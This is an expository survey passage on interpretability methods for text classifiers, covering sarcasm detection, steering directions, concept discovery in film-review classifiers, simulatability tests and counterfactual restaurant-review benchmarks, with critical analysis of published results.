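Readers who haven't seen the design should also judge every text. The researcher can build the vector from texts on which writers and readers agree, and report results for the rest separately. *Wazobia Eval* similarly pairs sarcastic expressions with sincere ones close in meaning, but paired sentences can still differ in their markers.

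### Stored comments as explanations

In *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, Wen and Rezapour (2025) describe a classifier that compares a new comment with stored examples, called prototypes, and shows the user the closest ones. They tried to avoid both word scores and lists of markers. They argue that when sarcasm works by analogy, word scores may be similar across the whole sentence and so explain little. They published the work at a workshop in March 2026.

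The classifier first turns a comment, together with the post it answers, into an embedding e. It then calculates how similar e is to each prototype p:

sim(e, p) = exp(−(‖e − p‖² + ε) / σ²)

Here ‖e − p‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, ε is a tiny constant, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. There are 20 prototypes for sarcastic comments and 20 for sincere ones. Each starts as the centre of a cluster of training comments and moves during training. Finally, the nearest real comment replaces it, so that people can read the prototype. For the largest dataset, the researchers searched a random tenth of the training data for this comment.

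A second part of the classifier separates a comment's sentiment words from the rest of its text. SiEBERT, a network trained to classify sentiment, produces an embedding of each. The classifier compares both embeddings with positive and negative prototypes made from sincere comments. A final layer converts a weighted sum of all the similarities into a probability of sarcasm.

Training rewards correct answers and prototypes that are close to comments of their own class. It also includes an incongruity loss. SiEBERT first labels the sentiment words positive or negative. If the comment is sincere, the rest of its text gets the same label, and if it is sarcastic, the rest gets the opposite label. A small network h then has to predict both labels from the similarities:

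L_inco = −(1/n) Σ [log P(h(w_words) = z_words) + log P(h(w_rest) = z_rest)]

The sum runs over the n training comments, w is a list of similarities to the sentiment prototypes, and z is a label. In "Oh no, a rainy day again! This is great!", the word "great" is positive, so training pushes the rest of the comment towards negative.

The label for the rest of the comment follows from the sarcasm label, so nobody checks whether the rest really is negative. If a comment has no sentiment words, a stock neutral-to-positive phrase takes their place. The loss therefore builds the incongruity theory into the classifier, so the classifier's behaviour can't count as evidence for that theory.

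Wen and Rezapour tested the method on 56,118 Reddit comments, 588 tweets and a collection of online dialogues. The table gives percentages for their RoBERTa version.

| | Reddit | Tweets | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best competing method | 81.0 | 97.9 | 81.8 |
| Accuracy, full classifier | 82.4 | 98.3 | 83.6 |
| F1, meaning only | 81.0 | 97.3 | 82.7 |
| F1, with sentiment embeddings | 81.1 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
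| F1, with the incongruity loss as well | 83.0 | 98.4 | 83.6 |

The lead on tweets amounts to about two tweets out of 588. The accuracy of 98% is also suspicious for a task on which readers disagree so much. Wen and Rezapour write that the hashtag #sarcasm identified the sarcastic tweets, and they don't mention deleting it from the text. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* describes this dataset's labels as manual and reports that they capture something different from the hashtags. So it is unclear which kind of sarcasm the classifier learned from the tweets.

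The sentiment embeddings alone changed F1 by at most 0.2 points, while the incongruity loss added 0.9 to 1.9 points. Wen and Rezapour report a largest gain of 2.9%, which doesn't match their scores. The gain may come from modelling incongruity, or from the extra training on sarcasm labels that the loss gives the sentiment part. One could test this by training that part to predict sarcasm directly and checking whether F1 rises as much.

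### What a reader learns from similar examples

One test comment answered a report that an Australian state might ban cigarettes for anyone born after 2000: "yes, because drug prohibition always work so well." These are the three nearest prototypes in the version that uses SBERT, a network for comparing sentences:

| Topic of the post | Gist of the comment | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| France may ban underweight models | At last, a problem that government can solve | 1.1187 |
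| Bolivia grows less coca after expelling the US drug agency | A joke about a "drug agency" and *1984* | 1.1244 |
| Australia debates gun control | Gun bans are odd where every animal is deadly | 1.1588 |

Wen and Rezapour find such examples more intuitive than word scores, especially when a comment has no obvious sarcastic words. The first prototype helps, since its writer also pretends to have faith in a ban. But the clearest similarity among the three is their topic, government restrictions. The researchers also describe the prototypes as similar in topic, and they highlighted the matching keywords by hand. A reader who wants to know why the comment counts as sarcastic still has to work out what the examples have in common.

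A simple test would be to replace the sarcastic comment with a sincere one, such as "Yes, because smoking kills thousands of people every year". If the nearest prototypes stay the same, they mostly reflect the topic rather than the sarcasm.

The display also leaves out part of the calculation. If σ is 1, the three similarities are 0.29, 0.28 and 0.26, so the nearest prototype is only slightly more similar than the other two, and the remaining 37 together could matter more than these three. Each prototype's influence also depends on its weight in the final layer, which the display doesn't show. The sentiment prototypes, which the classifier uses to represent incongruity, are missing too, and Wen and Rezapour acknowledge that they give no examples of reasoning with them.

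The classifier uses the stored comments in its calculation, which is an advantage over an explanation produced afterwards by a separate method. But Wen and Rezapour used only two worked cases to examine how well their explanations represent the classifier's reasoning. They didn't test whether the prototypes help people predict the classifier's output or recognise its mistakes. For now, the prototypes are better evidence of what the classifier compares a comment with than of what it treats as sarcasm.

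### Splitting sarcasm into smaller judgements

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, make incongruity explicit by dividing the decision into parts. Their system sends four separate prompts to the language model GPT-4.1-mini. In response to the first, the model rates how positive the text's literal meaning is, from −1 to 1. For the second, it describes a plausible situation in which someone might have written the text, and for the third, it estimates how most people would evaluate that situation, on the same scale. For the fourth, it rates how well the text fits a sarcastic intention, from 0 to 1.

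The system then subtracts the expected evaluation from the literal one and checks whether the two have opposite signs. Logistic regression, a simple formula with weights learned from labelled texts, combines the size of the difference, the sign check and the intention score.

Inoshita and Mizuno give two examples. The system correctly classified a sincere apology for interrupting a debate about evolution, but it missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness."

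| | Apology (sincere) | "Charming publication" (sarcastic) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal evaluation | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Expected evaluation | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Size of the gap | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sarcastic intention | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These numbers are easier to criticise than a list of similar comments. A reader can see that the system interpreted the praise literally and supplied a situation that deserved it. The sincere text even had the larger gap. The regression uses only these numbers, so their link to the final answer is exact. How GPT-4.1-mini produced them remains unknown, and its written reasons for them do not affect the decision.

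The system can't solve the opening example because it has to infer the situation from the text. For "The weather is amazing", it would probably infer sunshine and find no gap. If the system were given the fact that it was raining, the third prompt should return a negative number and the gap should be large.

The system averaged 75.0% accuracy on two sets of forum posts and the SemEval tweets, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 73.1% when asked directly. The system took 7.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.9 for GPT-4.1-mini. It had an advantage in accuracy because its regression was trained on labelled texts, whereas the direct prompt used none. Removing the intention score reduced accuracy substantially, while removing either the gap or the sign check had a smaller effect.

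This ablation raises doubts about the decomposition. Asking whether a text fits a sarcastic intention is almost the same as asking whether it is sarcastic, so the most important component largely repeats the original question. Inoshita and Mizuno formally define sarcasm as a difference in sign between the literal and expected evaluations, but only about a quarter of the test texts had such a difference. If half the texts were sarcastic, as in SemEval, at most about half of the sarcastic ones met the definition.

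The regression weights are also harder to interpret than they appear. The formula uses 24 quantities derived from the same three signals, including both "intention minus gap" and "gap minus intention". These two are negatives of each other, so the fitting method has to give them opposite weights. Inoshita and Mizuno take the opposite signs as support for their view that intention matters more than the gap, but the signs would be opposite whichever mattered more.

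### Directions for irony and sarcasm inside language models

If a language model represents sarcasm as a single direction in its activations, adding that direction as the model writes should make the text more sarcastic. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this technique, called steering, on four open models in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026). They calculated the direction by subtracting the average activation for literal image captions from the average for up to 500 human-labelled sarcastic texts. They then added it while the model continued a new caption. They did the same for irony, metaphor and idiom in up to six languages, and another language model judged the output.

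Sarcasm was the hardest to produce. When the direction and the output were in the same language, steering produced a statistically significant increase in 6 of 16 combinations of model and language, compared with 14 of 24 for irony and 21 of 24 for metaphor. In English, one model wrote sarcastic continuations 0.4% of the time both with and without steering. Making the added vector 50% longer didn't help this model and made most of its output incoherent. There is little to be sarcastic about in a photograph caption, so the task may explain some of the failure.

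The contrast set is a problem here, because sarcastic posts differ from image captions in much more than sarcasm. Liu and colleagues ran several controls:

- Random directions of the same strength usually left the rate of figurative language close to its normal level.
- When literal texts from the same sources as the figurative ones replaced the captions, one model's average gain for irony rose from 2.3 to 13.5 percentage points. Its gain for sarcasm stayed at 0.3.
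- Directions built from the wrong figures of speech, such as metaphor and idiom when the target was sarcasm, raised the average rate from 16.1% to 22.8%. Directions for the right figure raised it to 25.3%.

The last control suggests that almost three quarters of the gain was unrelated to the particular figure of speech. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may reflect genre, register and wording. They also built directions from 50 pairs of sentences with matched meanings, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and a literal version. Those directions still increased metaphor strongly. They built matched pairs only for metaphor, so the most informative control for sarcasm is missing.

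A model may represent sarcasm even when steering has only a weak effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that best changes the model's output. A sarcasm direction could therefore be useful for recognising sarcasm even if steering with it can't make the model's output sarcastic.

Sarcasm may also correspond to more than one direction. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from real ones, using questions from Twitter and Reddit. A probe trained on one website reached an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. But when probes from the two websites ranked the same questions, their top-ranked questions often overlapped by less than 20%. Some probes scored questions within a long argument highly, while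 others responded to the form of the question itself. A sarcasm vector could likewise pass a test on a second website and still represent only one kind of sarcasm.

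## Word groups found inside movie-review classifiers

In every case so far, somebody chose a concept and then looked for it in the model. This approach can't find a concept that nobody thought of. In discovery methods, an algorithm first groups words or stretches of text by the activations they produce, and a person or a language model then names each group. Researchers have tried most of these methods on film reviews, which the classifier only has to sort into favourable and unfavourable.

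### Recovering the decision from concepts

TCAV scores concepts one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether several high-scoring concepts together account for a classifier's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this, called completeness, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Completeness measures how much of the classifier's accuracy remains when its upper layers receive only concept scores.

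The method cuts a text into segments and takes the activation φ(xₜ) of each segment t. The score of a segment for concept j is the product φ(xₜ) · cⱼ, where cⱼ is the concept vector, and products below a threshold count as zero. A small network g turns the scores of all segments back into activations, from which the upper part of the classifier makes a prediction. If A_concepts is the best accuracy that any g can reach this way, completeness is

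η(c₁, …, cₘ) = (A_concepts − A_guessing) / (A_classifier − A_guessing)

A value of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues use an artificial example to show why concepts need to be tested together. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a text contains an odd number of three independent features, each present with a probability of one half. Knowing only two of the features doesn't help predict the answer, so any two have a completeness of 0, while all three have a completeness of 1. TCAV might miss all three because each feature raises the score in half the texts and lowers it in the other half.

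Training discovers concepts by adjusting the concept vectors and g together so that predictions match the texts' labels. A second objective keeps the groups readable by rewarding concept vectors that lie close to their nearest segments and penalising vectors that resemble each other.

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts, in the way that Shapley values divide a classifier's score among words:

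sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other concepts, m is the number of concepts, and completeness replaces the classifier's score. If one concept has a completeness of 0.6 alone, another has 0.7 alone, and the two have 0.9 together, their values are 0.4 and 0.5.

### Four groups in film reviews

Yeh and colleagues applied this method to a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. They used segments of ten consecutive words and looked for four concepts. To describe each concept, they took the 500 segments closest to its vector and counted the words in them, leaving out very common ones. They also added five of these segments, drawn at random, to the end of every test review. The classifier's average score was 0.516 before they added the segments.

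| Group | Frequent words, with counts | ConceptSHAP | Average score with added segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), ever (69), awful (42), waste (34) | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not (58), too (23), even (19), never (14) | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), see (16), love (15) | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent (50), perfectly (19), wonderful (19), hilarious (15) | 0.141 | 0.678 |

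The first two groups are both negative. Yeh and colleagues read the first as direct criticism of the film, the second as criticism expressed through words such as "not" and "doesn't", the third as remarks about the plot that neither praise nor criticise outright, and the fourth as strong praise. Nobody had specified the two kinds of criticism in advance, and an analyst using a single concept called "negative sentiment" would have merged them.

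The added segments moved the score in the expected direction for all four groups. But within each pair, the group with the higher ConceptSHAP value moved the score less. For example, group 2 has a higher value than group 1 but lowered the score by only 0.15, compared with 0.41 for group 1. Yeh and colleagues suggest that group 2 helps to identify mildly negative reviews, which group 1 would miss. This is plausible, because ConceptSHAP measures how many decisions a concept helps to recover, and a very strong phrase may occur mostly in reviews that can already be classified correctly from other concepts. Calling a concept "important" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the concept's ConceptSHAP value or to its effect on the score. The ConceptSHAP values add up to only 0.90, although they should add up to the completeness, so at least one of the published figures must be approximate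 or wrong.

The four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, this corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 88.8%. Completeness is calculated by comparing predictions with the reviews' true labels, not with the classifier's decisions. If the classifier and the concepts made their mistakes on different reviews, they would disagree on about 21% of reviews, even though their accuracy is nearly equal. The concepts could then explain how to classify film reviews without explaining this classifier's errors.

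High completeness is also easier to reach than it sounds. With only two classes, one vector that separates favourable from unfavourable segments might be nearly enough. In addition, g receives each segment's four scores separately. If the segments overlap as much as possible, a 200-word review has 191 segments, which gives g 764 numbers. A completeness of 0.97 shows that the four vectors retain most of the relevant information, but not that the classifier uses four concepts.

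### Clusters of words in context

Another way to find groups is to sort single word occurrences by their activations, as Dalvi and colleagues did with BERT. Their algorithm starts with every occurrence in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the occurrences and their group averages. For groups A and B with averages ā and b̄, the increase is

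|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖ā − b̄‖²

If the averages are 1 apart, the penalty for merging two single occurrences is 0.5, while the penalty for merging two groups of 100 is 50. The method therefore tends to avoid very large groups.

Dalvi and colleagues stopped merging at 1,000 groups, after two standard formulas for choosing the number gave unreliable results. Annotators looked at 187 groups, each combined with its nearest neighbour in the tree of mergers, and found that 142 of the combined groups were also meaningful. For example, American rock bands and British rock bands can be combined as rock bands. There is no single correct level of detail, so a statement such as "BERT has a concept for British rock bands" depends partly on where the researchers stopped.

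Few of the groups matched the categories that psychologists use. Only 15 of the 1,000 drew at least 90% of their words from a single category of LIWC, the word-counting program with the family list. This doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of family, since a direction in the activations can span many small groups. But BERT's groups usually won't match those in a published lexicon.

These groups describe a network but don't explain its individual decisions. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* presents LACOAT, a method that connects them to single predictions. LACOAT first clusters the activations that a classifier produces for the tokens in its training texts, including the marker token. For a new review, it uses integrated gradients to pick the tokens that together make up half of the total importance. A second classifier assigns each of these tokens to a cluster, and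 ChatGPT describes what the cluster has in common with the review.

The results differ by layer. In one example from a RoBERTa film-review classifier, the most important word at the first layer belonged to a cluster of comparatives and superlatives, both favourable and unfavourable. At the sixth layer, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At the last layer, the most important token was the marker, so the cluster consisted of whole sentences, and the display showed a random five.

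To test whether the clusters matter, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the chosen cluster from the marker's activation. This changed 44% of the RoBERTa classifier's decisions, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 0.14%. The random vector is a weak control because, in a space of 768 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any direction the classifier uses.

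A stricter control would subtract the average of another cluster with the same sentiment. In the last layer of this classifier, 95% of the clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one class, so subtracting the average of any favourable cluster from a favourable review might remove most of what made it favourable. The large effect is good evidence that the last layer separates the two classes, which it must do for the classifier to work, but much weaker evidence that the particular group shown to the user drove the decision.

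The displayed cluster may also be the wrong one. In a test on a BERT film-review classifier, the step that assigns tokens to clusters was correct 68% of the time at the last layer. The correct cluster was among its top five 94% of the time, so many errors probably involve neighbouring clusters. These may well have the same sentiment but a different subject, such as acting instead of plot.

### Selecting groups that change the output

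A group of words can help recover a classifier's decision without influencing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, give the example of "hot mess". "Hot" often appears with "mess" in bad reviews, so a discovery method might report a concept called "weather", even though removing that concept would not change the classifier's score.

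Their method, HI-Concept, keeps the basic design of ConceptSHAP and adds a reward for impact. During training, it sets concept scores to zero and measures how much the output changes:

L_cau = −Σ | h(g(v without cᵢ)) − h(g(v)) |

Here v is the list of concept scores, g turns it into an activation, and h is the upper part of the classifier. Training minimises L_cau, which favours concepts whose removal causes large changes. Another term keeps g(v) close to the classifier's real activation for unaltered texts.

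For a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, removing a concept changed the accuracy of the recovered decisions by 9.0 percentage points on average, compared with 0.06 for ConceptSHAP. The tradeoff was that all the concepts together recovered 93% of BERT's decisions instead of 96%. For Llama-7B, a larger language model, the average change was 28.7 points, compared with 1.6. But ConceptSHAP had failed on Llama before any concept was removed, recovering only 19% of its decisions, so this comparison is less informative.

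HI-Concept's advantage comes partly from training on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Training also adjusts g, not just the concept vectors. Nothing requires g to produce a realistic activation when a concept is missing, so training could make g's output change sharply in response to a zero. A large change would then be caused by g rather than the classifier. One could check for this by removing the corresponding phrases from real reviews and seeing whether the classifier's score changes by a similar amount.

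Zhao and colleagues also report completeness values far from those of Yeh and colleagues. ConceptSHAP's completeness for the BERT classifier was 17%, although it recovered 96% of the classifier's decisions. By the formula above, these figures could both be true only if BERT classified at most 55% of the reviews correctly. The two teams must have calculated completeness differently, so this 17% is not comparable with the earlier 0.97.

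### Training for concepts that people understand

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a new classifier, ECO-Concept, around its concepts instead of searching for concepts in an existing one. The classifier divides the attention of each token in a review among 20 concepts, adds up the attention each concept receives, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 20 totals. A reader can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to each score.

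After initial training, GPT-4o looks at ten strong examples of each concept and describes it. GPT-4o-mini then reads the description and highlights matching words in other texts. If A is the attention that the classifier gave to each word and S is the language model's highlighting, training adds a penalty of

L_com = average over concepts of [ β × ‖A − S‖² ]

The factor β is larger for concepts that have more influence on the classifier. S is zero for a concept that the language model can't interpret, which tends to reduce how much the classifier uses that concept.

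On IMDB, ECO-Concept was 93.7% accurate, the same as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. In a human test, participants saw four examples and had to find the one that didn't belong to the concept. They succeeded 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 63% with ConceptSHAP, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A language model found a clear meaning in 65% of ECO-Concept's concepts and 40% of ConceptSHAP's.

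Most of this difference doesn't seem to come from the feedback. A version with the other training terms, apparently before the feedback stage, already had a clear meaning for 12 of its 20 IMDB concepts, so the language model's feedback raised the number by only one. The seven concepts that still lacked a clear meaning may partly be a result of the design. Each token has to divide its whole attention among the concepts, so even words such as "the" and "of" must count toward some of them.

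ECO-Concept also differs from ConceptSHAP in that its concepts explain only its own decisions. A company that wants to know why its current classifier rejects certain reviews would have to replace that classifier with ECO-Concept, and the explanations wouldn't apply to past decisions.

### Sparse autoencoders for classifiers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a combination of many possible directions, of which it uses only a few for any one text:

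z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is a candidate concept, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted this to classifiers. Their ClassifSAE adds a second small classifier that must reproduce the original decisions from only some of the entries, which concentrates the relevant concepts in those entries. A further penalty discourages any concept from being active in more than about 10% of texts.

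The comparison of the methods covered seven language models and four datasets, including IMDB, with 20 concepts each. "Decisions changed" is the share of decisions that flip when a concept is removed from texts in which it is active. "Similarity" is how alike these texts are according to a separate network for comparing sentences, where 0 is the average for the dataset.

| Method | BERT: decisions changed | BERT: similarity | Llama 8B: decisions changed | Llama 8B: similarity |
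|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

With BERT, HI-Concept's concepts had by far the largest effect on decisions, while the texts grouped under each of ClassifSAE's concepts were the most alike. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that present methods involve a tradeoff between influence and interpretability. The Llama results fit this conclusion less well, since ClassifSAE's concepts had the largest effect and ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher on text similarity, although they write that ClassifSAE scored higher on similarity in every case.

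The similarity score depends partly on how often a concept is active. ClassifSAE's concepts were active in about 10% of texts and HI-Concept's in 39% to 62%, depending on the model. A tenth of a dataset can more easily be uniform than half of it, and a concept that is active in every text always scores 0, whatever it represents.

The measure also gives higher scores to concepts based on a shared topic. Reviews of horror films are similar when compared as whole sentences, but reviews that criticise through understatement may have only that in common. A concept like the second of Yeh's four groups could therefore be coherent to a human reader and still get a low similarity score.

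### Single neurons

All these methods look for directions that combine many neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up a layer's activations, because single neurons seemed unsuitable as concepts. Anthropic (2023) stated the usual view, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Work from autumn 2026 challenges this view. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

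If this also holds for classifiers, an analyst could collect the texts that activate each neuron most and skip the extra training. The groups would no longer depend on a chosen number of clusters or concepts. But one idea may be spread over many neurons, and the analyst would still have to name each group and test whether the classifier uses it.

A small experiment shows that labels for neurons can be wrong. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) studied the last 64 neurons before the output of a network that sorts news into four topics. They labelled each neuron using words typical of the texts that activated it strongly. GPT-4 then wrote new sentences with and without the labelled concept. Of 53 neurons tested, 31 responded strongly to at least 80% of the first batch of sentences containing their concept, and 25 of these did so again with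 a second batch.

Seven of these 25 neurons had the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", with the words in varying order. These place names were probably common in the dataset's "World" class. The neurons may respond to any international news, including sentences about an election in France. Das and colleagues checked that the neurons responded more to sentences with the concept than to sentences without it, but that comparison doesn't show whether they respond to Iraq specifically or to world news in general.

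### When a list of top words justifies a name

The same problem affects longer lists. In the first group that Yeh and colleagues found, the four most frequent words are "worst", "ever", "movie" and "seen". These words suggest direct criticism, but they could also come from one stock phrase, "the worst movie I've ever seen". "Waste" and "time", also on the list, form another. The list would be the same whether the vector had learned these two phrases or criticism.

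The listed words may also cover only a small share of a group's segments. "Worst" occurs 168 times in the 500 segments, so it appears in at most about a third of them. In group 3, the most frequent word, "movies", appears in at most 4%, so a name based on that list would describe only a small part of the group. "Movie" or "film" is on all four lists, so a word's count means little unless it is compared with the word's frequency in ordinary segments. The counts for "2" and "1" in group 2 are also hard to interpret. Yeh and colleagues interpret them as low ratings, but "minutes" is on the same list, so some may come from phrases such as "the first 2 minutes".

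A list without context can make even a coherent group look like a mix of unrelated topics. Zhao and colleagues criticise a ConceptSHAP group from a news classifier that contained "apple", "NASA", "Microsoft", "sun", "red", "super" and "game", because they think the last three words belong to sports news. But in technology news, "red" could come from Red Hat, "super" from supercomputers and "game" from video games. Reading ten of the original sentences would show which interpretation is right.

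The best way to test a concept's name is to use it to predict which new texts will activate the concept. For the first group, one could write segments for which the two explanations lead to different predictions, as in this invented example.

| New segment | If the group is direct criticism | If it is the phrase "worst movie I've ever seen" |
|---|---|---|
| "the acting is a disgrace from start to finish" | Active | Inactive |
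| "on the worst day of her life she meets him" | Inactive | Partly active |
| "easily the best movie I've ever seen" | Inactive | Partly active |

If the first segment activates the concept and the other two don't, the result supports the name "direct criticism". Someone who hasn't seen the top words should write the segments, because an author who knows them will tend to reuse them.

Language models can apply such tests to thousands of groups. Most commonly, one model describes a neuron based on the text that activates it most, and another uses that description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Feldhus and Kopf report that in an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. They also warn that language models often write overly broad descriptions, and that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at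 guessing patterns rather than the quality of the description.

Language models can also invent a connection. When LACOAT's prompt included the classifier's predicted label, ChatGPT explained how the review, the cluster and the label were related whether or not the label was correct, so the researchers left the label out. In their evaluation of 50 predictions, annotators found that the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, while ChatGPT's text helped in only 17.

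### Predicting the classifier from its concepts

Simulatability tests measure whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output, which even accurate concept names may not do. Zhao and colleagues showed participants news articles and asked which topic a classifier had chosen. The participants were right 72.5% of the time without help, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP and 80.5% with HI-Concept. Sun and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with ECO-Concept, from 71% to 87% on news and from 81% to 98% on beer reviews.

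In both studies, however, participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. If the display highlights "game" and "team" in an article, they can probably guess that the classifier predicted sports. People could score well without learning anything that would help them with the next article.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by separating learning from testing. A language model stands in for the user. It first reads a description of the task and the classifier's most important concepts, and may then see some examples with the classifier's decisions. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations for them. Some versions replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop the language model from simply doing the task itself.

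The team ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, methods and prompts with GPT-4o-mini. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of parts that can't cancel each other, came first overall. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, an older method that finds statistically independent directions. Two other classical methods did worse than no explanation. On IMDB, only matrix factorisation did better than no explanation. It requires activations without negative numbers, so the team had to train special versions of the classifiers for it.

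ConSim also found that describing a concept by the five words that activated it most worked better than using a label from OpenAI's o1 model. This only partly tests word lists against names, because o1 proposed its labels without seeing the concepts, and the team then matched each concept to the nearest label. In a later replication, top words also worked better than descriptions a language model had written specifically for the concepts, in five of six kinds of prompt.

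That replication, published by Poché and colleagues in September 2026, casts doubt on what such scores mean. The stand-ins bypassed concepts, as they had earlier been found to bypass word scores. On IMDB, their answers matched the reviews' true labels almost 100% of the time, with or without explanations, although the classifier had misclassified half of these reviews. The stand-ins were reading the reviews and ignoring how the classifier behaved. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

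Hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem. To show this, the researchers invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, so that the concept behind "Class_0" might be "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions, yet it beat every real method when the class names were hidden. Once a stand-in can match the label to "surgeon", it can classify the texts by itself. The four word groups from the film-review classifier could work the same way. If "excellent" and "wonderful" appear beside "Class_1", a stand-in can infer that this is the favourable class and classify the reviews without using the concepts.

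The stand-ins in the replication were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models might make better use of explanations. The gains were clearer for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on many of the classifier's mistakes and always including the explanation that only names the class.

A useful test for film reviews would focus on texts where the discovered groups predict an error. The second group suggests that the classifier treats "not" and "never" as signs of criticism, so it may misjudge "never a dull moment". A stand-in that has learned from the explanation should expect this mistake, while one that only reads the review would call it favourable.

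## Restaurant reviews and job applications: checking explanations against rewritten texts

One can also check an explanation without readers, by testing whether it predicts how the classifier's output changes when one concept in a text changes. This requires a counterfactual text, in which that concept has changed and the rest reads as it would have anyway, and such texts are hard to get.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the counterfactual texts in their benchmark, *CEBaB*. In January 2026, Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy, a benchmark whose counterfactual texts come from a language model. The two benchmarks give different results on which explanation methods work.

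### Reviews with one thing changed

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Workers each rewrote a review to meet a goal, such as making the service good, making it bad, or removing any opinion about it. Other goals concerned food, ambiance and noise. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown for each of the four concepts, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

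In a simplified example, the original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To make the service good, the worker changes "but rude waiter" to "and friendly waiter", and the rating rises from four stars to five.

For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the target concept now had the intended value, but the edits may have changed other things too. One pair meant to differ only in ambiance is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most labellers found a negative opinion of the ambiance in the first text and none in the second. The rating rose from one star to five, but the edit reversed the whole review. This pair comes from a small random sample, so it is hard to know how common such cases are.

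The workers also differed from each other. The benchmark has 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal, and the ratings of the two versions mostly differed by no more than one star. Such differences are less of a problem for averages than for single reviews, where they can be as large as the effect of an edit. Changing bad service to good raised the rating by only 0.98 stars on average.

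### Individual and average effects

If f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for a text x, and x′ is the counterfactual text, the individual concept effect is

f(x′) − f(x)

Here is the rude waiter again, with invented probabilities from a classifier that has three classes.

| Text | Unfavourable | Mixed | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…but rude waiter" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "…and friendly waiter" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
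| Individual effect | −0.15 | −0.35 | +0.50 |

The average concept effect is the mean of the individual effects over all pairs with the same change, here from bad to good service.

Abraham and colleagues calculated average effects for a BERT classifier that predicts the number of stars, and compared them with the effects on people's ratings.

| Change from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's rating | Effect on people's ratings |
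|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 stars | 1.84 stars |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

They conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. It ordered them correctly but gave service and ambiance too much weight. Restaurants with good food may also tend to have good service, and a classifier trained on ordinary reviews can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

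An average effect also depends on which reviews it covers. In people's ratings, removing a complaint about the food added an average of 1.37 stars, and adding praise to a review that didn't mention the food added 1.02. Changing a complaint to praise added 1.84, less than the 2.39 total for the two separate steps. The three averages come from different sets of reviews, so the first two don't have to add up to the third.

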